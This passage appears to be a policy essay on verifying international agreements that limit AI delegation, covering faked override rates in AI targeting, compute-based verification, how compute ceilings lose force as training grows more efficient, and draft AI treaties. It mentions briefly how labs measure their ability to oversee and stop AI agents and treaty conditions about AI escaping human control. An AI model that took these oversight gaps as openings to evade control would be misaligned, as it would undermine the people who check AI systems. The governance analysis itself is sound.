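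A state could easily fake a required override rate, the share of an AI system's proposed targets that officers must reject. Suppose the system proposes 1,200 targets a day and 4 per cent of them, or 48, are mistakes. Careful officers catch three-quarters of the mistakes and wrongly reject 1 per cent of the good targets. A second group of officers has orders to reject 4 per cent of targets and picks them at random. Both groups reject about 48 targets a day, but the second group catches only about two of the mistakes.

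| | Careful officers | Officers who reject at random |
|---|---|---|
| Targets rejected | About 48 | 48 |
| Mistakes rejected | 36 | About 2 |
| Mistakes approved | 12 | About 46 |

Both groups would report the same override rate. An inspector could tell them apart by adding 20 targets known to be wrong, since the careful officers would reject about 15 and the others about one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including cases like these when training overseers. A court or bank regulator could use them as a test, but no army would let a rival put false targets into its targeting system.

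The same work recommends that overriding a system should not hurt the careers of reviewers whose managers measure them on speed. A rival would find this even harder to check, because a state could follow every written rule about review and still quietly promote the officers who approve fastest.

### What verification research can check

Research on verifying AI agreements has mostly focused on computing power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes this focus partly to the difficulty of verifying software. Developers train the largest systems on thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. These are easier to find than the transfer of a decision from a person to an AI system.

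Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. The verifier has to confirm that a state uses its declared chips as it claims, and that it has no undeclared chips doing something else. They propose six layers of checks:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
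- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In principle, each of the six layers could verify compliance by itself, so a state that cheats would have to evade all of them. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could set up the other three sooner, but these depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The methods also cover only operations that use thousands of high-end chips for months, which excludes a weapon that runs a small model on a few chips. Baker and colleagues add that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule addresses the danger that led states to adopt it.

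Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also find that most of the methods they examine need years of research, although inspectors inside data centres could often substitute for them. One method they consider especially promising would restrict the flow of data in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not exchange enough data with other sites to join a large training run efficiently. This would be a useful check on training, but it would not limit AI delegation, because the same chips could still run a system that chose targets or made bail decisions.

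A verifier would need to know about every running copy of a model to enforce a rule about how it is used. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult. They suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre and monitoring that centre closely, but this can't work for a drone that carries its own model.

Even the checks on computing lack some advantages of nuclear inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that detectors at a border can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, but a smuggled chip gives off no such signal. Daley adds that information from a data centre can reveal how quickly a country could expand its computing power and which sites support military work. Better AI analysis makes this exposure worse, because a rival can infer more from the same harmless-looking records, including those it stored years earlier.

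Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears espionage releases less data, leaving its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. He proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which inspectors could extract proof of compliance without the surrounding secrets and the inspected state could confirm what they had taken. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but he considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state. Checks must also happen early enough. If a check finds a banned training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the other side can no longer prevent what happened.

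Much less work exists on checking who decides. Whistleblowers and interviews are probably the best available tools, and the choice of term can make them more useful. If each of the 25 officers at the headquarters had an independent 2 per cent chance each year of reporting that their reviews were a sham, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about 40 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single officer. A cap on decisions per reviewer could therefore help a rival even if the officers evaded it, because more people would be in a position to report the evasion.

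Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Such a system might refuse to fire until a person had approved the target. They think building these systems is probably feasible with current AI after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult with more capable AI. A rival would also need proof that the system it had tested was the one in the weapon.

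Rival governments have little reason to care who decides bail in each other's courts, but more reason to care whether AI companies let AI systems build the next generation of AI, since this could give one country a large lead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and stop AI agents' actions on its own systems. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams. This is the closest existing proposal to an outside check on whether people or AI systems make the decisions. But a company that invites evaluators can also limit what they see, and the Chinese and American governments would be unlikely to accept each other's officials as evaluators.

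### How a compute threshold ages

A compute ceiling limits how many calculations a developer may use to train a system. The limit is exact and a rival can partly check it, but it is a proxy that weakens as developers learn to build more capable systems with less compute.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast the computation needed for a given level of ability falls. They placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of threefold. At the higher rate, if a system needs C operations today, one of the same ability will need C/6ᵗ operations after t years.

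| Years later | Operations needed at threefold a year | Operations needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Two years after a ceiling of 10²⁶ operations was set, a developer could therefore match the most capable system it originally allowed while using only 3 per cent of the limit. Some proposed ceilings are already too high to cover most leading models. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The models below that level included some that had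 advanced the frontier.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. A reply noted that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. The news is certainly bad for a ceiling of 10²⁶. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would probably still have caught most of these models, but it would also cover many more developers.

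Lowering the ceiling each year would keep it relevant but make it harder to enforce. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and would let people keep up to 16 leading AI chips without monitoring. They calculate that 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only about a week to reach 10²². If the ceiling fell sixfold a year to match gains in efficiency, it would be 2.8 × 10²² after two years. The 16 chips could then reach it in about three weeks, so governments would have to track even smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues already expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

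In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss should go out of date more slowly than a limit on the number of computing operations, because loss reflects gains in efficiency. But a rival would have to test the model to confirm its loss, whereas it can estimate computing power partly from chips and electricity.

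None of these measures limits AI delegation directly. States and firms could hand more decisions to the models they already have, even if nobody trained a better one.

### What draft agreements fix and what they leave open

Several researchers have drafted treaties around a compute ceiling. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Parties to the proposed treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). That survey finds that treaty proposals generally set lower ceilings than existing laws. It also reports disagreement over whether to count only the first stage of training or also later training and the operations needed to run a model. If a treaty left this open, two governments could calculate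 different compute totals for the same system.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes a similar ceiling but focuses on how an agreement should end.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training | 10²⁴ operations, with monitoring from 10²² | A ceiling, with no level specified |
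| Left to a technical body | Urgent changes to the ceiling, for up to 30 days | Proposing the conditions for relaxing the ceiling |
| Left to governments | Approving any longer change | Accepting those conditions |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, then a possible two-year extension |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | Four months' notice, in extraordinary circumstances |

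Scher and colleagues prefer numbers because qualitative words lead to disputes over interpretation. Their draft also contains a general ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a system above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. SALT II's rule for counting launchers by type was a similar shortcut.

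Other parts of the draft are much looser. A state could respond to a suspected violation with sabotage or even military force if it had "credible evidence" and its action was "necessary and proportionate", so the most dangerous decisions would depend on some of the vaguest words. The agreement's council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus. It would have to approve every inspection of a suspected secret site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a lower ceiling once the 30 days had passed. The council would settle disputes about as well as the Standing Consultative Commission did, which worked only when both governments wanted a solution.

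A review every three years would be too slow without the technical body's emergency power. If training became six times more efficient each year, the same number of operations would do 216 times as much by the first review. To slow these gains, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Inspectors would find such research much harder to detect than a data centre, because a few people could do it with ordinary computers.

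Finke surveyed earlier treaties, including START I, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the ozone agreements, and found none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. They mainly set terms for a state that wants to leave early. He recommends that a new organisation spend the five years working out when developers could safely exceed the ceiling. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

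This would leave the hardest question open until states knew more, much as the ozone convention did, but the ceiling would apply from the start. However, a state that expected to gain from the agreement's end could refuse every proposed condition and wait. Finke also acknowledges that developers could use a fixed term to prepare to expand as soon as it ended. A rival that saw the preparations might start its own.

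He bases the four months' notice on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, so that the remaining parties would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement caught up. Scher and colleagues want a year's notice and would require a departing state to give up or disable its large groups of AI chips before it leaves. Their terms would protect the other parties better, but a state determined to leave would probably refuse to meet the chip requirement, and few governments would sign an agreement that included it.

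Both drafts limit how developers build AI systems, not which decisions a state may delegate to those systems. Scher and colleagues come closest to limiting delegation in a suggested first stage, in which the United States and China would declare that they would avoid using AI for "certain prohibited purposes", but they do not list the purposes.

### One limit in three forms

The five terms suggest that a checkable limit on AI delegation should start with a few fixed weapons and a physical rule. A limit on nuclear launches could take a specific, a vague or a two-layer form:

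- **Specific.** Each party shall keep every computer that runs a neural network disconnected from the launch equipment of its land-based missile silos. A launch shall require two officers to turn separate keys. The other party may inspect ten silos a year.
- **Vague.** Each party shall maintain appropriate human control over its nuclear weapons.
- **Two-layer.** No party shall let an automated system of any kind launch a nuclear weapon unless a person with the authority to do so has ordered that launch. An annex sets physical rules and inspections for listed weapons, starting with silos. The parties shall update the annex every year, and it does not define the ban.

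The third version is modeled on the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a general ban covers chemicals not listed in the schedules. The table shows how each version applies to four events.

| Event | Specific | Vague | Two-layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors find a neural network connected to a silo's launch equipment | Clear breach | Disputed, because an officer could disconnect it | Clear breach of the annex |
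| A state connects a new kind of AI that is not a neural network | Not covered | Disputed | Clear breach of the annex, if it covers all automated systems |
| A state deploys a nuclear torpedo that chooses when to attack | Not covered | Disputed | Banned, but hard to prove |
| Two officers turn their keys whenever an AI system tells them to | Allowed | Disputed | Probably allowed, and hard to prove either way |

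The specific version gives a rival the clearest evidence, but a state could avoid it with new software or a new weapon. The vague version might cover everything in the table, but it would settle none of the cases. The two-layer version covers the torpedo from the start and gives negotiators a reason to add it to the annex, but it would take longer to negotiate because both sides would have to agree on each part.

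The officers who always obey the machine are a problem for all three versions. Drafters could make real decisions more likely by requiring the officers to see the original sensor data before the AI system's recommendation. Inspectors could check that the control room had a display that showed the data first, and they might learn from interviews whether anyone looked at it, but a rival would have to accept considerable doubt.

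Breaches of the two layers could also have different consequences. The agreement could allow retaliation only for a breach of the annex, so that any response would depend on evidence both sides could recognise. A suspected breach of the general ban would go to a consultative commission, which could discuss adding the new weapon to the annex. A state might exploit the delay, as the Soviet Union did before the two sides defined "heavy" missiles. To limit the damage, the agreement could require each party to declare a new type of nuclear weapon before deploying it, and let the other party suspend its obligations if they had not agreed on an annex entry within a fixed period.
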